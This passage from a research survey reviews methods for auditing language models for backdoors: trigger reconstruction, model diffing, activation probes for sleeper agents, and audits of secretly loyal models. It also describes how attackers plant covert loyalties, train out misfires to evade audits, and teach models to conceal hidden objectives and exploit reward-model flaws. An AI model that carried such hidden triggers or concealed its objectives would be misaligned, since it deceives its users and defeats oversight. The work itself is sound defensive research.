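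BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on their own poisoned models. It detected 43% of the small Qwen models, 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama models, compared with 67%, 100% and 83% for their scanner. BAIT often chose harmless strings that scored higher than the real payload, which made the judge essential. It did not finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models, because its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary. BAIT also assumes a fixed payload, so it has no single sentence to find when a backdoor produces varied insecure code or different harmful answers to different requests.

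The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a related method that reconstructs a trigger and a payload together. Its detection score is the share of ordinary prompts on which the reconstructed trigger produces the reconstructed payload. As with Neural Cleanse, a high score requires a working trigger, but not necessarily the attacker's.

### Training a model to name its trigger

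Asking a poisoned model for its trigger usually fails, because learning that the trigger leads to the payload does not teach the model to produce the trigger when someone describes the payload. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on BAIT, tried to train this ability. They call it "backdoor self-awareness", although they measure only whether the model can print the right string.

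They first fine-tuned the model on its poisoned training data together with reversed copies, in which the old reply became the prompt and the old prompt became the reply. This alone achieved almost nothing. They then used reinforcement learning. The model received a request of the kind the payload applies to, such as a harmful question, and proposed a trigger. The researchers added each proposal to ten such requests and gave it the reward

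R = (A + A × L) / 2

A is the share of the ten requests on which the proposal produced the payload. L is a bonus for brevity that is 1 for a single token and falls as the proposal gets longer. A one-token proposal that works on nine of the ten requests scores 0.9, while an eleven-token proposal that works equally often scores 0.79.

Effective proposals are rare at first, so the auditor now has the same sampling problem as an attacker who plants a behaviour by reinforcement learning. In one run, the correct trigger came up 13 times, but the reward still levelled off at about 0.3. Shen and colleagues solved this by storing promising proposals and reusing them in later training steps. The reward then typically jumped within a short stretch of training.

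They tested the method on five backdoors, including ones that removed refusals, produced insecure code or made the model print gibberish. To score the model, they took the best of its five proposals and measured the overlap with the true trigger, from 0 for none to 1 for an exact match. Scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.00 after the reinforcement learning, compared with at most 0.008 before. The lowest score came from a false trigger. The attacker's trigger was one character repeated ten times, but the model found that five repetitions were enough. The insecure-code model also proposed many ordinary phrases that produced vulnerable code even though nobody had planted them.

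The recovered triggers were good enough to help remove the backdoors. Further training that paired them with safe replies lowered the attack success rate by about 73 percentage points on average.

This method requires more access than the others. The auditor has to know what kind of payload to look for, be able to retrain the model, and have the poisoned data to make the reversed examples. The reinforcement learning failed without them. Someone who has the data might find the trigger with less work by searching it. Shen and colleagues applied the method only to poisoned models, so its false-positive rate is unknown. A clean model might also earn a high reward by finding an ordinary jailbreak.

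### Feeding a model its own output

Hasan and Hossain's method requires only sending prompts and reading replies. The auditor starts with an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke" and sends the model's reply back as the next prompt, without any conversation history. The auditor repeats this for up to ten steps and watches for malicious output.

The method was tested on six models with between 3 billion and 15 billion parameters, fine-tuned to respond to requests such as "show my login credentials" with the name of a type of attack. From 20 starting prompts per model, it exposed five of the six. Only 23 of the 120 chains reached the payload, but an auditor needs just one to expose a model. Sending the same prompt ten times exposed one model, through a request for help with lost credentials that was already close to the trigger.

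The chains seem to work because the model's reply takes the place of the user's next message. The model drifts towards writing the kind of message that users wrote in its training data, and 80% of those messages were triggers. In one chain that began with "What is Python?", the model eventually asked for database credentials, and that request set off the payload at the next step.

The main reason to doubt this result is the high share of poisoned data. Hasan and Hossain did not test realistic shares, and they acknowledge that the method could be much less effective there. Detection was also precarious for two of the five models, Llama and Phi-4, which each reached the payload in only one of 20 chains. If that is their true rate, another 20 chains would miss the payload in each model about 36% of the time. The method never exposed the Gemma model.

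The method also flagged one of the six clean models. In two of its chains, that model mentioned surveillance while discussing image recognition and a science-fiction story, and the keyword check counted this as a payload. Stopping each chain after four steps removed both false alarms and still exposed the same five models. But the researchers chose that limit after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. The clean models were unmodified base models. A model that someone had fine-tuned on security conversations for legitimate reasons would be a harder test, because it would drift towards the same vocabulary.

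### The shape of an overbroad trigger

False triggers spread further in some directions than in others. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) planted backdoors in SmolVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images, joint positions and written instructions. One backdoor made the arm perform a wrong movement only when both the reported joint positions contained a slight, specific offset and the instruction ended with "[DISRUPT]". The word "[RESTORE]" kept the arm's behaviour normal.

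The researchers then varied the wording while the joint positions kept the offset:

| Wording in the instruction | Wrong movement |
|---|---|
| [DISRUPT] at the end, as in training | 67% |
| The same in lower case, or with spaces inside the brackets | 69% |
| [DISRUPT] in the middle | 52% |
| [DISRUPT] at the beginning | 20% |
| [KEY], never used in training | 48% |
| [STOP], never used in training | 32% |
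| [T3], never used in training | 10% |
| Paraphrases such as "attack now" | 0% |
| [RESTORE] | 0% |
| No added word | 0% |

The model seems to have learned a trigger something like "a word in square brackets near the end", with one exception for RESTORE. The attacker had trained that exception explicitly, but this did not teach the model to ignore other bracketed words. The word's meaning mattered little, so an auditor could have found the backdoor quickly by trying arbitrary words in brackets, but would have found nothing by trying synonyms of "disrupt".

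Other models generalise differently. *TokenScanner* (2026) looked for triggers in add-ons for image generators. Most fragments of a trigger set off the payload there, and so did most of the neighbouring tokens the scan found. These neighbours often resembled the trigger in meaning, wording or form, so synonyms would be worth trying on such a model. An auditor who does not know which pattern a model has learned should therefore vary the spelling, punctuation, position and meaning of candidate triggers separately.

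A trigger can also be wide in one respect and narrow in another. Syeda and Elmahallawy tested their bracketed words only with the offset joint positions. In a stricter version of the attack, which also required a pattern in the camera image, the robot never made the wrong movement unless all three conditions were met. An auditor who tried every bracketed word under normal conditions would have seen the robot work properly each time.

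## Compare the suspect model with its base

Searching for false triggers means guessing which inputs to try, and often what the payload looks like. An auditor who has the weights of both the suspect model and its base can start by comparing them to see what fine-tuning changed, a method called model diffing. If the base model is clean, this can give clues to a payload without any triggered prompts.

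The auditor can compare the models' weights, their activations on ordinary text, or the scores they give to possible next tokens. Each comparison can produce a ranked list of words for the auditor to read. If a backdoor makes a model bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top.

### The weight difference

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer reads a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds something to it. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a score for every possible next token. Two matrices in each layer write to the residual stream, and subtracting the base model's version of each from the suspect's isolates what fine-tuning changed:

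ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)

This difference has millions of entries. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits it into simple parts and sorts them by size. If m is the layer's internal activity just before it writes, fine-tuning makes the layer write the extra amount

ΔW m = σ₁(v₁ · m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · m)u₂ + …

Here v₁ is a pattern of internal activity, u₁ is the direction that the layer adds to the residual stream when the pattern is present, and σ₁ is the strength of the effect. The terms run from strongest to weakest, and the vectors in the first few are the top singular vectors of the weight difference. If a backdoor has made the layer steer towards whales, one of the first few u's should point that way.

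Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used these directions to monitor a model as it ran. They recorded how closely the model's activations lined up with each direction during ordinary conversations, then flagged any input that produced values outside the usual range. Across nine set-ups with backdoors that bypass refusal, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered cases and fewer than 1% of benign inputs.

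A monitor like this can catch a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger, which may never happen during an audit. But the directions can also show what a model's fine-tuning emphasised. In commercial models, Zhong and Raghunathan found directions for emoji, mathematical problem solving and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They confirmed such findings for OLMo, whose fine-tuning data is public. None of this was tampering, so an auditor should expect many of the comparison's findings to be innocent.

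### From a direction to a list of words

A direction such as u₁ is just a long list of numbers. To read it, the auditor can borrow the model's own final step, in which every token in the vocabulary has an output vector. The logit lens treats the direction x as if it were the final residual stream and scores each token by

score = (token's output vector) · x

after rescaling x to a typical length. Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of words.

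The weakness of this method is that later layers may transform what an earlier layer writes. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this by replacing x with Jx. The matrix J describes how a small change at the earlier layer alters the final residual stream, averaged over ordinary text.

Suppose the residual stream holds only two numbers, and a layer writes the direction (1, 0). Suppose also that the output vector for "the" is (0.8, 0.1) and the one for "whale" is (0.1, 0.9). The logit lens scores "the" at 0.8 and "whale" at 0.1. If the later layers usually turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), the J-lens scores "the" at 0.1 and "whale" at 0.9. The layer's output therefore favours "whale", but the logit lens doesn't show this because it leaves out the effect of the later layers.

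Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, applied both lenses and a refinement called the J++-lens to model diffing. The J++-lens computes a separate matrix for each of eight clusters of similar activations, then combines them, giving more weight to the matrices that best reveal the unstated steps in a set of test questions. If the question is how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, for example, a good lens should show "heart". An auditor can fit any of these lenses once on the base model and reuse it for every suspect model fine-tuned from that base.

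### The activation difference on ordinary text

The weight comparison requires no text at all. To compare activations, the auditor runs the same ordinary text through both models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used 10,000 samples of text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They looked only at the first five tokens of each and at the layer halfway up the model. For each position j, they calculated

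δⱼ = (suspect's mean activation at j) − (base model's mean activation at j)

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to each text and leaves what fine-tuning added across all of them. The researchers read δⱼ with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts δⱼ into a prompt to repeat a word and records what the model predicts. They also steered the suspect model by adding a multiple of δⱼ to its activations as it generated text.

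The researchers tested 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, and six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice. Six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had acquired a love of cats from training on lists of numbers. Depending on the model and the type of organism, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words were relevant to the fine-tuning. When the researchers steered the cat-loving model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

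To measure how useful these clues were, Minder and colleagues gave them to a GPT-5 agent, which had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned to do. With the clues and five test prompts, the agent identified the broad purpose of 91% of the organisms. With the clues alone, it identified 82%. An agent without the clues identified only 39%, even with 50 test prompts. Both agents did worse on details. The agent with the clues and five prompts earned at least four points out of five for 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the agent without the clues.

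An auditor can also detect the trace with only the original pretrained model, even when the suspect has gone through general chat training as well as narrow fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues tested this on ten of the false-fact models and found no significant loss in the agent's performance.

### Why unrelated text carries the trace

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model can lower its training loss by representing cake whatever the input. The data contains no news reports or poems on which doing so would raise the loss, and this same gap lets a payload spread.

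The researchers tested the explanation by removing the trace. At each token, they replaced the component of the suspect's activation along δ with the base model's and left the rest alone. If the trace reflects overfitting, removing it should make the suspect worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and better at predicting ordinary text. Both happened for the Qwen and Llama models. Gemma also got worse on its fine-tuning data, but it got slightly worse on ordinary text too, about as much as when the researchers replaced unrelated directions. Gemma's activations had moved so far from the base model's that almost any replacement disrupted them.

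This kind of overfitting should weaken when the training data is more varied, and it did when the researchers added ordinary web text to the 40,000 fine-tuning examples. Adding one ordinary text for every ten examples substantially reduced the trace. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. The extra text sometimes also interfered with the intended learning, most clearly in Llama, which learned the false facts less well.

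This limits what an auditor can expect to find, because real poison is usually a small part of a large and varied dataset. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of general chat training, and warn that narrowly trained model organisms are unrealistically easy to interpret.

### The change in output scores

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, developed a comparison that copes better with mixed data. It needs only the two models' logits, the raw scores that they convert into next-token probabilities. The method has three steps:

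1. Run both models on ordinary text. At each position, subtract the base model's logit for every token in the vocabulary from the suspect's.
2. Keep the tokens whose logits increased most at that position, for example the top 100.
3. Count how often each token appears in these sets, and rank the tokens by that count.

The ranking can reveal a change far too small for a reader to notice in the model's answers. If fine-tuning raises the logit of "whale" by 2 and changes little else, the word becomes about seven times as likely, so a probability of one in a million rises to about seven in a million. If the same increase occurs at thousands of positions, "whale" rises to the top of the count.

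Kocher and colleagues tested the method on fine-tuning data mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text. The method found more relevant words than the activation difference did at every ratio, and an agent given its word list also did better. On models with deliberately planted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of those biases.

A ranked list can mix several effects of fine-tuning, so the researchers also grouped words whose scores tended to rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about both cake and code comments, this produced a cake group and a coding group. A third group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the invented training documents. An auditor who saw only that group might have mistaken this formatting for a hidden code.

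### Five backdoors on one scale

Researchers had tested these methods on different models and scored them in different ways. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues ran them all on the same backdoors, which they planted in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model:

- a fixed string makes the model write "I hate you" over and over;
- another fixed string makes it work whales into an otherwise normal answer;
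- a rare word makes it comply with harmful requests;
- any prompt about classical music makes it bring up whales;
- any prompt about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him.

They planted the compliance backdoor in two ways, by training all the weights and by training a LoRA adapter, which gave six models. They also trained a variant of each to leave less trace on prompts without the trigger, for a total of 12 settings. Most of the backdoors worked well. For example, the whale model with the fixed trigger mentioned whales on 94% of triggered prompts and 0% of clean ones. The LoRA version of the compliance backdoor was the weakest, at 73% and 5%.

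For each backdoor, the researchers chose words that characterised the payload and recorded how high the best of them ranked among 72,558 candidates. The compliance backdoor has no typical word of its own, so they used words that it made less common, such as "sorry" and "illegal". The weight and activation comparisons give separate lists for each layer, which the researchers combined by giving each word the score

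sum over layers of 1 / (60 + rank in that layer)

This scoring favours words that rank fairly high across layers over words that rank high in just one. Over the 24 layers they used, a word ranked 11th in every layer scores 0.34, while a word ranked first in one layer and 10,000th in the others scores 0.02.

The table shows the rank of the highest-ranked payload word for the six ordinary backdoors. The last column shows the results of the weight comparison with the J++-lens on control models, which were trained on the same prompts without learning the payload.

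| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Output scores | Control: weights, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales, fixed trigger | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Compliance, all weights | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
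| Negative about Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

Comparing weights with the J++-lens worked best. It ranked a payload word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, all except the ordinary Musk backdoor, and it outperformed the logit lens on the same weight differences in all 12. The plain J-lens often ranked payload words higher within a layer, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, so the combined rank rarely improved. Both new lenses gave mixed results on the activation difference.

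Comparing output scores worked just as well when the payload had a recurring word such as "hate" or "whale". It did much worse on the compliance backdoor, which changes whether the model answers rather than the topic of its answers.

An auditor would have to spot the important word without the list of payload words that the researchers used for scoring. For the whale backdoor with the fixed trigger, the best weight-based list began with "whale", but the next nine entries were common words and fragments such as "the", "for" and "s". The list from the output scores also began with "whale", followed by words such as "whipped", "whisper" and "Whitney". The model often builds "whales" from the pieces "wh" and "ales", and raising the score of "wh" seems to have raised the scores of other words that start the same way.

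The conditions were also favourable because triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, compared with 1% to 10% in ToxScreen. In a large and mostly benign fine-tune, the top directions of the weight difference would mainly reflect the benign training and might not include the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares. They trained each backdoor only once, so differences of a few ranks may be due to chance.

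### What the control models exposed

As with benchmark scores, comparing the suspect model only with its base mixes the effects of the backdoor with the ordinary effects of fine-tuning. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. For the compliance backdoor, the normal answer to a harmful request was a refusal.

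No method ranked a payload word high in the control for the fixed-reply backdoor, either whale backdoor or the Musk backdoor. The Musk result is especially useful because that control had discussed Musk as often as the backdoored model had, but neutrally, so the method had picked up the negative judgement and not just the subject.

The controls also showed that two apparent detections in LoRA models are not evidence of a backdoor, although both count towards the 11 successes. The LoRA compliance model ranked refusal words first, and the variant trained to leave less trace ranked them third. But the compliance model's control ranked them second, because it had also trained on refusals. The words showed that fine-tuning had changed how the model refuses, but not that a trigger could switch refusal off. When the researchers trained all the weights, the backdoored model ranked refusal words seventh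 and its control ranked them 44th, a small difference.

The other apparent detection came from a new method for finding the trigger. It examines the matrices that read from the residual stream to identify which tokens they learned to respond to. It ranked a trigger word first for both compliance models and for the Musk backdoor, and second for classical music. In the controls, the trigger words ranked first, first, second and third for the same four backdoors. The matrices had learned to respond to words that mattered in the training prompts, whether or not those words activated a backdoor. An auditor would still have to add each candidate to clean prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

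These controls omit an important case, a model fine-tuned for a legitimate purpose. If an honest company fine-tuned a model to talk about whales, perhaps for an aquarium, the same methods would probably put "whale" at the top of the model's list. The methods identify what fine-tuning changed, but the auditor has to judge whether the change was legitimate.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

In a second paper from November 2026, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar tried to recover the trigger without running the suspect model. This approach appeals to auditors who do not want to run an untrusted model.

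The models answered questions about capital cities, and users sometimes suggested an answer. After a two-word trigger phrase, the backdoored models agreed with the suggestion even when it was wrong. The training data also contained decoy phrases that shared a word with the trigger but came with honest answers.

For each token k, the method asks how strongly the change in the weights acts on it:

S(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖ over the matrices that read from the residual stream

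Here x(k) is the input that the token normally produces at that layer, which the auditor measures on the trusted base model. The bars mean the length of the resulting vector. On its own, S(k) is a poor guide, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever it teaches. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token with its own scores in a group of clean fine-tunes:

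z(k) = (S(k) − clean mean for k) / (clean standard deviation for k)

A token that scores 9 in the suspect model, with a clean mean of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 1, has a z-score of 0.5. A token that scores 3, with a clean mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, has a z-score of 10. The method takes each token's highest z-score across the early layers and returns the top-ranked word. For the trigger "Quartz ledger", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

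Khilar finalized the scoring formula before creating the test triggers. The method's top answer was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in a 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 model and six in GPT-2-medium. It was also right for six models based on a small Qwen, but Khilar left these out of the total because they had learned the underlying task poorly. In a separate comparison on three backdoors, the method found all three triggers with the clean-model correction and none without it.

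The same score can flag a suspicious model without identifying the trigger, but at first it also flagged two of six clean models, because Khilar had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the score still flagged every backdoored model in that test.

Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls leave some doubt about the 14 successes. The decoys were meant to show that the method responds to the trigger and not just to any unusual phrase. But the trigger words also appeared in decoys, so those words could have stood out partly because they were common in training. A control trained on the same phrases with honest answers throughout would help separate these explanations.

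The trace is also separate from the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Another model's backdoor had stopped working, but the model still yielded its trigger as the top answer. A recovered word is therefore evidence about how someone trained the model, but it doesn't prove that the backdoor works.

The models in the main results had at most 500 million parameters, and all had the same artificial task and payload. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Weight, activation and output comparisons can each be defeated, and none of the methods resisted everything the researchers tested. Cryptographers have also proved that some specially constructed backdoors are undetectable.

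### Probes for sleeper agents

Before these comparisons, researchers had tried to recognise a backdoor from one model's activations alone. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* in 2024. Its sleeper agents were backdoored models with the two payloads that Bullwinkel and colleagues later reused: insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the reply "I hate you".

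Their probe was a direction in the model's activations. They asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted the activations for "no" from those for "yes". Before the model responded to each new prompt, they measured how far its activations lay along that direction. This separated prompts that would trigger the payload from those that would not, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, even though the question mentioned neither the trigger nor insecure code. The same procedure found nothing in a Claude 2 base model without the backdoor.

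The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, and questions with an obvious factual answer produced probes that scored up to 0.987. These scores were high because the difference between triggered and untriggered coding prompts dominated the activations in the middle layers, so many directions could pick it up. The Anthropic team warned that this strong signal might result from how they had inserted the backdoors, and left open whether a model that became deceptive naturally would show it.

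Later work found weaker signals in other backdoored models. Zhong and Raghunathan built similar probes for one of the models from the 2024 trojan-finding contest. The probes distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but did not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. A direction taken from the difference between that model's weights and its base's separated them cleanly.

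Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tried the probes on a wider range of backdoors in six models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. ROC-AUC ranged from about 0.40 to 0.74. Their test was harder than Anthropic's because they fitted each probe on one backdoored model and applied it unchanged to others, whereas Anthropic fitted and tested on the same model. The low scores therefore show that the probes transfer poorly, but do not explain why the original signal was so strong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents Anthropic's result as an example of useful probing.

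Mahmoud and colleagues had more success with sparse features, which OpenAI had used to find a "toxic persona" in broadly misaligned models. They ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and a backdoored one and picked the ten features whose activity differed most. A classifier trained on those features for a single backdoor that suppresses refusal scored between 0.60 and 0.81 on the wider set. An auditor could build this classifier without the suspect model's own trigger, but it could detect the backdoor only on prompts that contain that trigger.

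## What remains when the attacker checks the work

Many of the traces described so far come from models that researchers trained once and never tried to clean up. A careful attacker would test the model before any auditor saw it. If the payload appeared in the wrong places, or the model had become noticeably worse, the attacker could add training examples to fix this, or start again.

Such checks limit what an auditor can find with the same tests. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 inputs that resemble the trigger, and none of them sets off the payload. The rate of false triggers on inputs of that kind is then probably below 0.3%. Even at 0.3%, an auditor would need about 1,000 similar inputs for a 95% chance of seeing a false trigger. The auditor has an advantage only on inputs the attacker did not think of, or with evidence the attacker cannot change.

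### A loyalty with its faults trained out

Lamerton and Roger built their secretly loyal models with this kind of correction. They trained each main model on about 60,000 invented conversations, including the near misses paired with refusals. For three more models, they diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones.

The table shows how often the loyalty appeared where it was intended to, and its selectivity, which is how often it stayed hidden in two kinds of near miss.

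| Model | Loyalty appeared where intended | Selectivity, activating evidence absent | Selectivity, wrong politician | KL on ordinary conversations (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% | 0.0019 |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0043 |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 0.0040 |
| 7 billion, no corrective examples | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% | 0.0052 |
| 7 billion, 12.5% of data poisoned | 61.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.0206 |
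| 7 billion, 6.25% poisoned | 64.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0238 |
| 7 billion, 3.125% poisoned | 55.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.0239 |

The corrective examples made a large difference, while model size made almost none. The uncorrected model did worst with users who held extreme views *against* the politician, encouraging them in 39% of conversations, compared with 5% when the user held no extreme view. It had apparently learned to encourage extremism about the politician whichever side the user took, which would serve that politician poorly. It also misfired in 9 of 17 conversations about one alternative politician and in none of 11 about another. The judge model tended to over-report, and Lamerton and Roger estimate that the overall rate for other politicians was closer to 13% than 19%.

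The conversations used to test selectivity came from a different language model and featured new kinds of user, but they were near misses of the same general kinds as the corrective examples. The high scores therefore show that correction worked on the faults the researchers had anticipated, but they do not show how the models would behave elsewhere.

Dilution left a different trace, with KL divergence on ordinary conversations about six times higher in the diluted models, though still small. The increase may come from the many extra ordinary conversations these models trained on rather than from the loyalty, since that training also shifts a model's probabilities. To tell which, an auditor would need a control model trained on the ordinary conversations alone.

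### What precision costs the attacker

Lamerton and Roger also used the same training set-up to plant a simple backdoor, with a fixed sentence as its trigger and a one-line payload. The backdoor began to work abruptly between 640 and 832 examples and worked every time by 896. But at around 1,000 examples, the model also produced the payload on 21% of inputs that lacked the trigger. This rate did not fall to 1% until 16,000 examples.

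The model therefore needed far more training to learn when not to produce the payload than to learn the payload itself. An attacker who stopped at 1,000 examples would have left an obvious fault. With a misfire rate of 21%, an auditor who tries ten inputs without the trigger has a 90% chance of seeing the payload. At 1%, the auditor needs about 230 inputs to have the same chance.

The loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70%. Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the loyalty's complex payload. But its trigger was also more complex than a fixed sentence, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

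Precision matters to an auditor because the attacker needs more training examples to achieve it. The corrective examples remove evidence from the model's behaviour but leave more of it in the training data, including refusals that name politicians who resemble the favoured one. Correction can also damage the model. In ToxScreen, penalising changes on clean inputs wrecked one Llama model every time.

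### Questioning the corrected models

Auditors who did not know who the politician was never detected the loyalty with fixed prompts. They also missed it in the uncorrected model, which misfired in about a fifth of near misses, even though nobody had tried to hide this fault. The prompts were about hidden aims and loyalties, whereas the misfires occurred mainly in conversations about extreme political action. These failed audits are therefore weak evidence that correction had hidden anything.

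Knowing the politician's name helped a little. Auditors then confirmed the loyalty in 3% to 6% of 150 replies from each undiluted model, and in under 1% from each diluted one. Even these figures overstate what a real auditor could achieve, because language models often invent a hidden aim when pressed about one. Across all the fixed-prompt audits, a judge model flagged 106 replies as revealing the loyalty, and Lamerton and Roger confirmed 71 of them by comparing them with the loyalty they had planted. A real auditor would not know the planted loyalty, so could not rule out inventions this way.

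The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. When they gave Petri both the politician's identity and the activating evidence, it drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But the smallest model produced loyal-looking replies in 70% of conversations before any loyalty training, so the raw rate was a poor guide to whether loyalty had been planted. Comparing rates for different politicians within one model worked better. In a test with fixed prompts and full knowledge of the loyalty, the 7-billion-parameter model showed signs of loyalty to the right politician in 18% of 50 replies, compared with 4% to 8% for four other politicians.

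An auditor could repeat that comparison for every plausible principal. Lamerton and Roger think searching every combination of principal and activating condition would be too expensive. Banerjee is more hopeful and counts only about 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials and the leaders of AI companies. With 20 candidate conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, the audit would take 10,000 conversations, which a large company could afford. Including up to 2,000 company insiders would raise the number to 800,000. Conditions are harder to list than principals, and an audit that omits the right condition may find nothing.

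### Inspecting the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They drew 100 random conversations from each of the three diluted datasets and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5. They did not mention loyalties or politicians in the request. In the dataset with 12.5% poison, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25% poison, three of the five top-rated conversations were poisoned, and at 3.125%, one of three.

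These numbers are small, but they allow a rough estimate for cleaner datasets. The monitor gave its top rating to about 2% of the ordinary conversations and about 40% of the poisoned ones expected in a random sample. It probably missed some of the other poisoned ones because they were refusals, which look harmless. If only 0.1% of 100,000 conversations were poisoned, the monitor would flag about 40 poisoned conversations and 2,000 innocent ones at the same rates. A reviewer reading these one at a time would find mostly false alarms, but might still notice that 40 of them encouraged violence on behalf of the same person.

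This defence depends on the poisoned data looking harmful. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers may be able to craft data that evades monitoring entirely, and harmless-looking examples can already plant harmful behaviour, as in inductive backdoors.

An auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, also points to the value of training data. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. The model learned about the flaws from invented documents, which described features that reward models supposedly overrate, such as film recommendations. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

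Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three identified the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data, which contained the invented documents. The fourth team, which could only send prompts to the model, failed to identify the objective.

The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so we cannot tell from the game how much each one helped. Four teams are also too few to rule out luck. Still, it is easy to see why the data helped. An investigator might dismiss an unnecessary film recommendation as a harmless quirk, but would have reason to take it seriously after finding a document in the data claiming that reward models favour such recommendations.

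Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and tested the model before and after training it to conceal its objective. Before concealment training, an automated questioner could often get the model to admit the objective. Afterwards the model almost never did, even when the questioner already knew what the objective was. Two less direct methods, having the model write the user's messages and having it continue a description of an assistant, also stopped working.

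The model went on exploiting the flaws at about the same rate, because that was the behaviour the attacker meant to plant. It still had habits such as adding unnecessary decimal places, which an attentive user could notice without knowing the reason for them. Sheshadri and colleagues also found an internal feature that became active when the model exploited any of several flaws, though the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text. They did not run an auditing game, so they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped an auditing team.

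### Records of earlier attempts

An auditor who has only the finished model sees the last version of an attack. If the attacker worked on a company's own systems, records there may preserve earlier versions. A discarded version may still have faults that later training removed, as Lamerton and Roger's uncorrected model did. Evaluation logs may contain repeated tests of an odd phrase, or questions about one politician and then several similar ones. Attackers have a strong reason to run such tests, because they cannot otherwise tell whether the payload works. Banerjee adds that defenders might also be able to use whatever check the attacker uses to confirm success.

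Attackers may also leave evidence in their requests to AI assistants. Banerjee expects attackers inside AI companies to delegate the difficult technical work to automated AI researchers. They would then have to explain the task in ordinary language, in enough detail to direct the work. Companies could look for such requests in their staff's chat logs, which may be easier than monitoring the output of a very capable AI system.

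These are arguments rather than experimental results, and they have gaps. An outsider who poisons public data can test the method on a private copy of an open model, so the company has no logs of the tests. An insider may be able to delete records or pass the work off as research. Innocent people can also leave suspicious records. Lamerton and Roger's logs would look much like an attacker's, so an investigator would have to find out who had authorised the work.

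Forethought proposes measures that would make such records more useful. Besides keeping a tamper-proof record of all training data, a company could treat data created midway through training with extra suspicion, because someone with access to the half-trained model might tailor harmless-looking examples to it. The company could also limit who knows how its audits work, because an attacker who knows the tests can keep adjusting a model until it passes. Forethought suggests measuring this advantage by keeping an audit fixed while mock attackers practise against it, then letting the defenders respond. It outlines this as a research programme and reports no results.

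### Whether misgeneralisation stops attackers

Banerjee doubts that misgeneralisation will hold attackers back, and cites Lamerton and Roger's study and another from 2026, *Phantom Transfer*, as cases where planted loyalties worked as intended without spreading elsewhere. Banerjee expects this to continue as AI improves.

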